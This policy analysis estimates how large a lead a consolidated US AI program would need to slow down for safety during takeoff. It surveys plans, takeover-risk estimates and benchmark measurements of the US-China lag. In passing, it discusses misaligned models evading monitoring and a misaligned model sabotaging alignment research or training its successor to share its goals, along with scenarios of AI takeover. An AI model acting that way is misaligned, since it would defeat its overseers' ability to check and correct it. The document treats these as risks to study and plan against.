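# How large a lead a consolidated US AI program would need over outside developers

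## A merged American program and the developers left outside it

A consolidated AI program would combine the leading American AI laboratories into a single project led by the US government. Its goal is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and preferred the Apollo program.

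Although the commission wanted the United States to win a race, other people are interested in a merger because it might stop developers from racing. Developers race when they work faster, or with less care, than they would if no rival could get there first. Laboratories inside one program would have much less reason to race each other, but the program would still have rivals outside it. How far ahead of them would it need to be to slow down for safety without being overtaken?

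### What a merger would absorb

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the government could use the Defense Production Act to centralize AI development without buying the companies. The Act lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and facilities and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. With those powers, the government could claim so much of the country's computing hardware that nobody else could train a leading model, which would resemble nationalization. The text of the Act seems to permit this, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

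The main reason to merge American AI developers is to pool their hardware. *Why America Wins*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5 to 10% and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's at barely 1%. According to the essay, what matters is how much computing power a single project has. The figures predate 2026 and have surely changed since, but the reasoning would hold for other shares.

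Precedent suggests a looser arrangement than a full merger. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a survey of earlier technology projects, found that the government led 78% of the megaprojects in its sample and 23% of the past AI developments. Where the government led, it mostly worked through consortia and private contracts. Companies under contract keep their own staff and plans, so a program built this way might preserve much of the competition.

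The potential for profit also makes it harder for a merged program to include every developer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. A government could forbid new entrants at home but not abroad. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how a national project would bring in other projects, domestic or foreign.

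### Who stays outside

Outside developers are all those who build advanced AI and are not in the program. They fall into three groups, which overlap.

Startups are the easiest developers to overlook in a merger of large laboratories. Intology is a small company whose research agent, Locus, does AI research by itself. Locus scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model by further training, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Locus was running on Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without special scaffolding. Anthropic's newer Fable 5 scored 41.8%. So a startup can get better results from a leading laboratory's model than the model gets unaided, at least on this narrow kind of research. But a startup of this type is a weaker rival than its score suggests, because a merged program could stop selling it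 access to the model it depends on.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, which anyone can then download and run. One such developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped an American coding leaderboard in July 2026 with its open-weight model Kimi K3. No government can recall a model after publication. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, stresses that users can also strip out whatever safeguards the model has. The paper cites an independent assessment which found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

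Foreign laboratories are outside American jurisdiction, and some have state backing. According to Anthropic, China's military already uses models from DeepSeek, a private company, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and lobbies for tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so its descriptions of them deserve some caution. Most of the major Chinese laboratories have also published open weights, though Anthropic says they are starting to keep their best models private.

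The program's lead is how far it is ahead of the closest outside developer, American or foreign. Most American writing on the subject measures only the lead over China. If a merger left out one strong American laboratory, a year's lead over China would do little to ease the pressure on the program, because that laboratory might be only two months behind.

### Why a lead might reduce racing

The case for wanting a lead runs in four steps.

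1. A developer with a rival close behind takes a large risk by waiting, since the rival may reach the most powerful systems first. It therefore has a reason to hurry.
2. The further back the rival is, the less a given delay adds to that risk. A month's pause uses up half of a two-month lead and about 4% of a two-year one.
3. The danger is greatest in the takeoff period, the stretch from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A month of extra care is worth more there than a month earlier on.
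4. A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore go at full speed until takeoff, slow down during it, and still finish first.

Slowing or pausing while still ahead, and using the months for safety, amounts to spending the lead.

Forethought's research note, revised in March 2025, has the most careful statement of how the American lead affects racing with China. It argues that racing depends mainly on the size of that lead, and that a wider lead gives the United States less reason to hurry. The note places the crucial time for a pause between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens human survival and safety and governance work is particularly valuable. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing, a consequence the note calls somewhat paradoxical. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooled hardware would let it reach takeoff four months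 sooner. If China's pace stays the same, the lead at takeoff is ten months, and the United States can use the extra four months to go slowly later.

That argument depends entirely on China's pace staying the same. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, and they give several reasons why merging might not widen the lead at all, ranging from a matching Chinese effort to American bureaucracy. They tentatively conclude that centralizing is probably bad on balance, because it would concentrate so much power in one project. One can therefore accept that a lead reduces racing and still think a merger is the wrong way to get one.

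The argument predates their note. Its best-known version appears in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on the coming of superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected that safety might require a delay of, say, six months in the middle of the takeoff, or the diversion of a large share of computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. With "a healthy lead, say 2 years", the democracies could "cash in" part of it for that purpose. With two months, they would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly race. Aschenbrenner offered the two figures as illustrations of a comfortable lead and an alarming one, and derived neither. He did not examine the range between them, where a real program's lead would probably fall.

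Later versions keep the same structure but differ in detail. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying American models might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, whereas a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks. One scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* involves almost no government action. In it, one or more companies with some concern for alignment gather as much computing power as they can, "to buy time to burn on alignment later".

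Some people who take the danger just as seriously reject this approach. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, rate a US national project as low in risk from misuse but high in risk of war, authoritarian lock-in and losing control of the AI. They favor building the means for an international halt. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* departs even further from Aschenbrenner. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Developers would not need a lead under this plan because they would not be free to race ahead.

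The disagreement is largely about whether such restraint could last. Aschenbrenner thought a treaty fanciful because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. If he is right, a lead is the only way to gain time. But if governments can check on each other well enough to make cheating slow or visible, the lead matters much less, and trying to widen it may do harm by convincing the other side that it is in a race.

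### Three ways to measure a lead

"Six months ahead" can mean several things, and they come apart as soon as the leader slows down.

Suppose the program's best model scores 150 on some common scale of ability and the best outside model scores 138. The *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the two developers' best models at one date, is 12 points. The *calendar lag*, also called the raw lead, is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. If the program's models first reached 138 six months ago, the calendar lag is six months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models "several months or more" behind, and Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes a narrowing lead. Both are most naturally read as referring to calendar lag.

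*Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. It depends on the follower's speed from now on, about which the calendar lag tells us nothing. If the outsiders gain three points a month, they need four months to make up the 12 points. If they gain only one point a month, perhaps because they had been relying on the leader's work and now have nothing new to copy, they need a year. At steady speeds,

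$$\text{catch-up time} = \text{calendar lag} \times \frac{\text{leader's past speed}}{\text{follower's coming speed}}$$

The program gained its 12 points in six months, or two a month. For that six-month lead, the formula gives 6 × 2/3 = 4 months in the fast case and 6 × 2/1 = 12 months in the slow case, which is three times as long.

A program could also slow down without stopping. If it advanced one point a month while the outsiders advanced three, its lead would shrink by two points a month and last six months. Whether it stopped or slowed, it could not safely use the whole period, because by the end the outsiders would have caught up, very likely in the middle of takeoff, and the pressure to rush would fully return.

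### Where policy stands

As of December 2026, the American laboratories are separate companies in open competition, and the federal government relies mainly on a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The parties are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chip designer Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it and called it only "a start".

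On 3 December the six companies agreed to a schedule. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither the pact nor the schedule pools computing power or limits anyone's pace of development.

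Discussion of public ownership has grown over the same months. In June, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Within days, the R Street Institute opposed state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October, Ackerman was demanding a full takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Equity stakes would not amount to a merger, though, because the partly government-owned laboratories would still be separate and competing.

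If Washington merged the American developers into one program, that program could slow down without losing its lead only if the safety work took less time than the nearest outsider needed to catch up. How long that work takes depends on which tasks have to be done during takeoff. The program would have more time for them if it started further ahead or if outsiders caught up more slowly once it slowed down. Even with a large enough lead, the program might not slow down, because it may be unsure how far ahead it is, and a follower that saw it pause might speed up.

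## What the months of lead have to pay for

A program that slowed down during takeoff would need to find out whether its newest models had goals that their developers never intended. If they did, it would need to withdraw them and understand what went wrong before training the next ones. It would also need monitoring that a smarter model could not evade, and security good enough to keep outsiders from stealing the models during this work. The program could do some of this beforehand, but not all, because the models it most needed to check would not exist yet.

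Published estimates of how long such work takes range from two months to more than 25 years. These are the judgments of a small group of researchers, several of whom work together, and nobody has measured the actual time.

### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes five plans, each suited to a different amount of political will. It estimates how much time the more ambitious plans would leave for work on misalignment.

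- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It allows about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B needs a committed US government, which secures one to three years of lead and devotes them to a focused safety effort.
- Plan C needs only a willing company. The leading developer spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment and aims for a quick handoff to AI systems, even a "janky" one.
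- Plan D has little institutional support. A small team inside a company gets a limited amount of computing power, which it uses to extract safety research from the models and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E has almost nobody working on the problem, so the main task is to increase political will.

A consolidated program would be a version of Plan B, provided that the government actually used its lead for safety.

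The plans differ in their goals as well as their length. A handoff means leaving safety research, and eventually most important decisions, to AI systems because people can no longer keep up. A company with six months is unlikely to solve alignment in general, but it can try to produce one generation of models trustworthy enough to continue the work, and then rely on them. A program that wanted people to keep checking every step would need far longer. People who disagree about how many months are needed therefore partly disagree about when humans can safely hand over the work.

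Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 7% figure may be optimistic. *AI 2040*, which he later co-wrote, puts the risk under its own international plan at 19 to 30%, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario.

### Burning the lead

The AI Futures Project uses the word "burn" for spending a lead. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation, explained the idea in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. His Plan B assumes a committed US government and no strong international agreement. The government builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AGIs it can still control, and has them spend the lead on alignment research. It works with willing AGI projects and sabotages unwilling ones, such as Chinese projects. Marsh did not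 estimate the chance of a takeover under this plan, whether by AI or by people using it, but he thought a takeover would be about half as likely under an international agreement.

*AI 2040* uses the same letters differently. In its Plan B, the United States merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the major American laboratories into one project under the president's ultimate control, and sabotages China to widen the lead. "Burn the lead" is now Plan C, in which the leading laboratory slows down on its own. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The table gives his estimates as Hamamoto reports them, with the time gained calculated relative to an outright race.

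| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Time gained | Risk of misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | about 5 years | 28% |
| B: merged US program that sabotages China | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | about 1.5 years | about 6 months | 55% |
| C: leading laboratory slows by itself | about 1.1 years | about 1 month | 60% |
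| D: race | about 1 year | none | 75% |

Lifland measured takeoff up to the point where AI could seize control, which may come before or after it beats top experts at nearly everything. He was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but was confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The risks in the last column exclude war, which the authors consider a serious danger of Plan B.

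Time alone cannot explain these estimates. Moving from Plan D to Plan C gains about a month and cuts the risk by 15 percentage points, while Plan C+ adds five more months and cuts it by only another 5 points. The bigger change between D and C is how much the leading developer cares about safety, since a race, as Lifland defines it, may put as little as 1% of resources into it. He expects a race to include about 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A to include a million. Plan A's takeoff is only six times as long, so it would include more than 800 times as much safety work per year. A merged program that gained a year but kept a race's level of safety staffing would benefit little from the extra time.

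The authors also disagree about the risk of misaligned takeover under Plan C. Greenblatt puts it at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put it at about 70%. They wrote the same scenario and had much the same evidence, so the gap probably reflects how hard each expects alignment to be.

On these figures, a careful program would want at least a year and could make good use of three. One year is the minimum in both Greenblatt's Plan B and Marsh's, and it is roughly what Lifland thinks a merged program could gain if it limited its sabotage to cyberattacks and supply chains. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they know each other's work. The year is also measured in catch-up time, so the raw lead could be longer or shorter.

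### How long takeoff would last anyway

A slowdown adds to the time takeoff would need at full speed, and forecasts of that time vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks takeoff into stages. First, AI takes over all of a project's coding, which speeds up experiments. Next, it has to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste. After that, AI research no longer needs people. If research taste improves faster than new ideas become hard to find, each advance comes sooner than the last and takeoff can be over in months. Otherwise, progress slows until more computing power arrives.

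Lifland gave a 30% chance that the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, so AI that merely beats top experts would arrive somewhat sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), which the newer model replaced, had a median of about one year for a similar stretch, with wide error margins. Kokotajlo has said he trusts the newer model less on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts.

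The length of takeoff affects how much difference a given slowdown makes. An extra year would more than double a nine-month takeoff but lengthen a three-year one by only a third. A slow takeoff would also give the program more time to do ordinary safety work without falling behind, but the program would not know in advance whether takeoff would be fast or slow.

### Why late months are worth more

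In *AI 2040*'s account of a race, AI software research runs at five times its present speed when AI first automates all coding, and at 250 times by the time AI beats top experts. At 250 times, a month brings about 20 years of progress at today's pace. A program that took a month to respond to a warning sign might find the model already long out of date. But models late in takeoff are also far better researchers, so each month of safety work can accomplish more.

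This affects how a government should slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, considers a rule that would make companies use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Fixed shares like these gain most of their time while AI abilities are still fairly low, when extra time is worth least. An alternative is to require companies to do AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months ago. Such a model is not much worse than a new one early on but is far behind late in a fast takeoff, so the rule slows progress most when progress is most dangerous.

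Saving all the months of lead for the end is risky too. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has automated coding until more dangerous milestones have passed. If security is poor, going at full speed early on gives rivals better models to steal. Very capable models are also only useful helpers if they are honest. A misaligned model assigned to alignment research could sabotage the work or train its successor to share its own goals.

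The same proposals include a worked example. Suppose takeoff would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Outside assessors judge how much risk each company is running, and the government sets a limit. The AI Futures Project supposes that this could reduce the chance of takeover to around 40% with the United States still ahead of China. For three leading companies, it works out the average limit at roughly 1% per company per month, which is consistent with a takeoff of 18 months:

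$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18}\approx 0.42$$

These inputs are illustrations, not measurements, and the proposals express high uncertainty about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. They also don't separate the improvement due to extra time from the improvement due to better precautions. The authors expect a slowdown by the United States alone to gain "at most a year or so", because they think China would take about a year to catch up.

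Under the formula, extra months reduce the total risk of disaster only if they lower the monthly risk enough to offset the longer exposure. If the slowdown added a year and the monthly risk stayed at 1%, the total would rise to about 60%, because three companies would each run that risk for 30 months instead of 18. Merging the companies would lower the total, since one developer running a 1% monthly risk for 18 months has about a 17% chance of disaster. But that assumes a program with everyone's computing power would be no more dangerous than a single company, which is doubtful.

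### Preparing for the outsiders' models

The lead also gives society time to prepare for models that outsiders build later, since making the program's own models safe would not protect anyone from those. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in 2025, meaning the interval between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to almost anyone who wants it. She argued that governments would struggle to prevent the spread, because the cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, and that they should use the interval to make society more resilient.

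The lead needed depends on the danger. A model that can find flaws in widely used software can also help fix them, but hospitals and power companies still have to install the fixes. Defenses against engineered diseases would probably take longer, because they need factories and stockpiles as well as research. If the first outside developer to catch up publishes its model's weights, the program loses its lead over all the others at the same time.

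The best time to pause for defense may differ from the best time to pause for alignment. A program that pauses just after reaching a dangerous ability can study it and help others prepare, and outsiders have nothing newer to copy. Slowing down just before that point shortens the buffer, because outsiders keep approaching it. But alignment researchers might well prefer the earlier pause, so that the program doesn't have the dangerous model until they understand its predecessor.

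Defense also depends on people outside the program knowing what is coming. Marsh warned that leaders in a national race could easily claim strategic reasons for keeping the best models to themselves. A secretive program might then have excellent tools for finding software flaws while the banks and hospitals that needed them went without. The nine-month rule would tend to get models to outsiders sooner, since companies would probably release each one publicly before they could use it for their own AI research. In its recommendations, Noahpinion treats resilience as a separate task from extending the American lead. That seems right, because better defenses are useful no matter who builds the dangerous model or how large the lead is.

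### Disputes over how much time is enough

Some people think a year is more than necessary. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, in which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collects responses to *AI 2040*, includes the objection that alignment is easy and the market can take care of it. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence implies anything near omnipotence. An older post, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, makes the milder claim that there is a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding takeover even with little further growth in the effort to prevent it. Even if that is true, an extra year could still make survival much more likely. The need for a year depends largely on whether methods that work on today's models will still work on models that understand the tests better than the testers do.

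Others think a year is far too short. The plan Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* involves "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one person who had worked on *AI 2040* for months favored either a shutdown of more than 25 years or tight limits on computing power that might gain 15 to 30 years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that even *AI 2040*'s main plan would work as written. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. If he is right, a program that used its lead for automated alignment research could become more confident over the year without becoming any safer.

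Getting decades would require an agreement, which could fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that *AI 2040* gives its own plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. A program's one-year lead is a poor substitute for ten years, but it may be the only time available.

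A program can also waste its lead. If it had a year and used the first four months to hire researchers and argue over the rules, it would have eight months left. In *AI 2040*'s account of Plan C, the leading laboratory reluctantly pauses on the verge of full automation. Competitors catch up, China closes in, and work resumes after a few months with safety teams that are too small, too rushed and too optimistic about what they have achieved. A forum post on preparing for a slowdown, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, expects the first phase to involve several quick decisions that are hard to reverse, so it recommends doing as much of the preparation as possible beforehand. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government and companies start now by vetting auditors and trying out a requirement to devote 5 to 20% of computing power to safety.

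## How far ahead the leading American laboratories are

A merged program would start with whatever lead its laboratories already had. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best American ones, which is less than the year a careful program would need. Some American companies are closer to the best models. These estimates measure the gap in calendar time, and they vary a great deal depending on the tests used.

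### How to calculate a lag

To calculate a lag, researchers need one scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, rarely works for long, because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how the index works. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students and exam questions on one scale. Each model has an ability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

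$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the results at once, so it can compare two models even if they have few tests in common.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The leading laboratories passed that score between August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 (150.0), and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model to score higher than K2.6, and more than eight if counted from GPT-5, the last to score lower. If the leaders improved steadily between those two releases, they reached 151.6 in late September, and the lag is just under seven months. All three estimates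 are defensible because laboratories improve continuously but the public sees new models only on release days.

The capability gap is even more sensitive to release dates. When Moonshot released K2.6, the best model on the index was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, about six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost eight points even though Moonshot had not slowed down.

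To smooth this out, Epoch AI averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was eight points. This test is generous to open-weight models, because Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

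In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. The average covered almost three years, from January 2023, so the change from three months to four is weak evidence that the leaders have pulled away. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results arrive, so gaps from different editions are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, scored 144 in the October edition and 147 in the May one.

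### The published estimates

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests Chinese models on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gives the five fields equal weight. Its method is similar to Epoch AI's, except that CAISI assigns a difficulty to each task instead of each benchmark.

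CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company.

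Other estimates cover only cyber ability, such as finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of ECI for cybersecurity.

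| Source and date | Follower | Ability | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best open-weight models | general | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models | general | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
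| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | general | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models were gaining. But AISI warned that these models might not repeat the large jumps that two American models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. Barry's longer estimate of the lag in October may partly reflect the April jumps, though he used different tests.

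The newest strong Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took 93 days to match an American model on an index that is only weeks old. That would be a lag of about three months, but the figure is hard to weigh because the article doesn't name the American model.

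### American companies just behind the top

The leading American laboratories are often within a few points of each other on ECI. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were about three points ahead. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That put Anthropic five points ahead of OpenAI and eight ahead of Google. The best open-weight models were also eight points behind the leaders early in the year.

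A merger would almost certainly include Google. Meta is more likely to be left out, and it has been close behind the leading laboratories. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3. A program of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore have had a lead of only about two months that spring, however far behind the Chinese laboratories were. Amazon is further back. EconoTimes reports that its Ergo model took 177 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5.

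Startups are harder to compare with the leading laboratories. Some, like Intology, build on a leading laboratory's model, so their results are weak evidence of what they could do without it. Others train their own models. According to scaling01, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has announced a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which its chief executive has described as similar in size to the Opus and GPT models. Size is a poor guide to ability, but a startup that can train such a model could compete even if the program stopped selling to it.

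A program could absorb these companies or leave them as rivals. Each one it absorbed would increase its lead over the nearest outside developer, until the nearest one left was a foreign laboratory or a company too small for the government to have noticed.

### Why the estimates disagree

The blogger scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was about five months behind the leading American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but only one and a half months behind on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. One headline about the release read *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026), although both of scaling01's estimates still put Kimi K3 behind.

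The difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. Tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. It beat every American model at designing web pages, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Its cyber results were worse. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's code, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

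The two indexes disagreed again in October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Astra shared first place on ECI at the time. A program that relied only on the Artificial Analysis index could conclude that it had no lead.

Chinese developers also seem to do better on public tests than on private ones. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its ability. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, but about eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation. On three mathematics competitions, it came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, it scored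 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. The mathematics scores are closer partly because the problems have become easy for both models, and two models that get nearly everything right must have similar scores.

The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks, where open models trail the best closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. Some of this difference may be spurious. Private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models so that the developers never see the questions, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which count as private. CAISI's result is less likely to be spurious, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled, reproduced one of the company's own published scores and committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

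Even private tests may make the trailing developer look closer than it is, because most of their tasks have answers that are easy to check. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of benchmarks but said they still preferred Fable for daily work (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Some of that preference was for the software Anthropic builds around the model, but the rest suggests that the lag is longer in real work than on tests.

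Release dates can also distort estimates of the lead, because laboratories finish models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. These delays cancel out if both sides wait equally long, but scaling01 suspects that American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly, which could add a month to the real lag. In July, scaling01 also presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished the successors to their public models, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason why its figure may be too low.

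These problems suggest that the American lead over China is longer than public indexes of general capability show. Six to nine months seems a reasonable guess for 2026, with the lower end more likely in coding. This reasoning does not apply to Meta or Google, which also test extensively and hold models back.

### Why months mislead when progress speeds up

If the leader starts improving faster, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. Public scores suggest the leaders have sped up.

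According to Bogaart and colleagues, ECI scores have risen faster since late 2024, when laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than even that trend predicted. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by about 1.1 points a month. From then until Fable 5.2 in November, it rose by about 2.2 points a month. A six-month lag would equal about seven points at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point, and it accounts for a third of the later rise.

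One possible cause is that AI now does part of the research. Developers' own reports may not be enough to determine how much this matters. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized an Anthropic risk report, partly because a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

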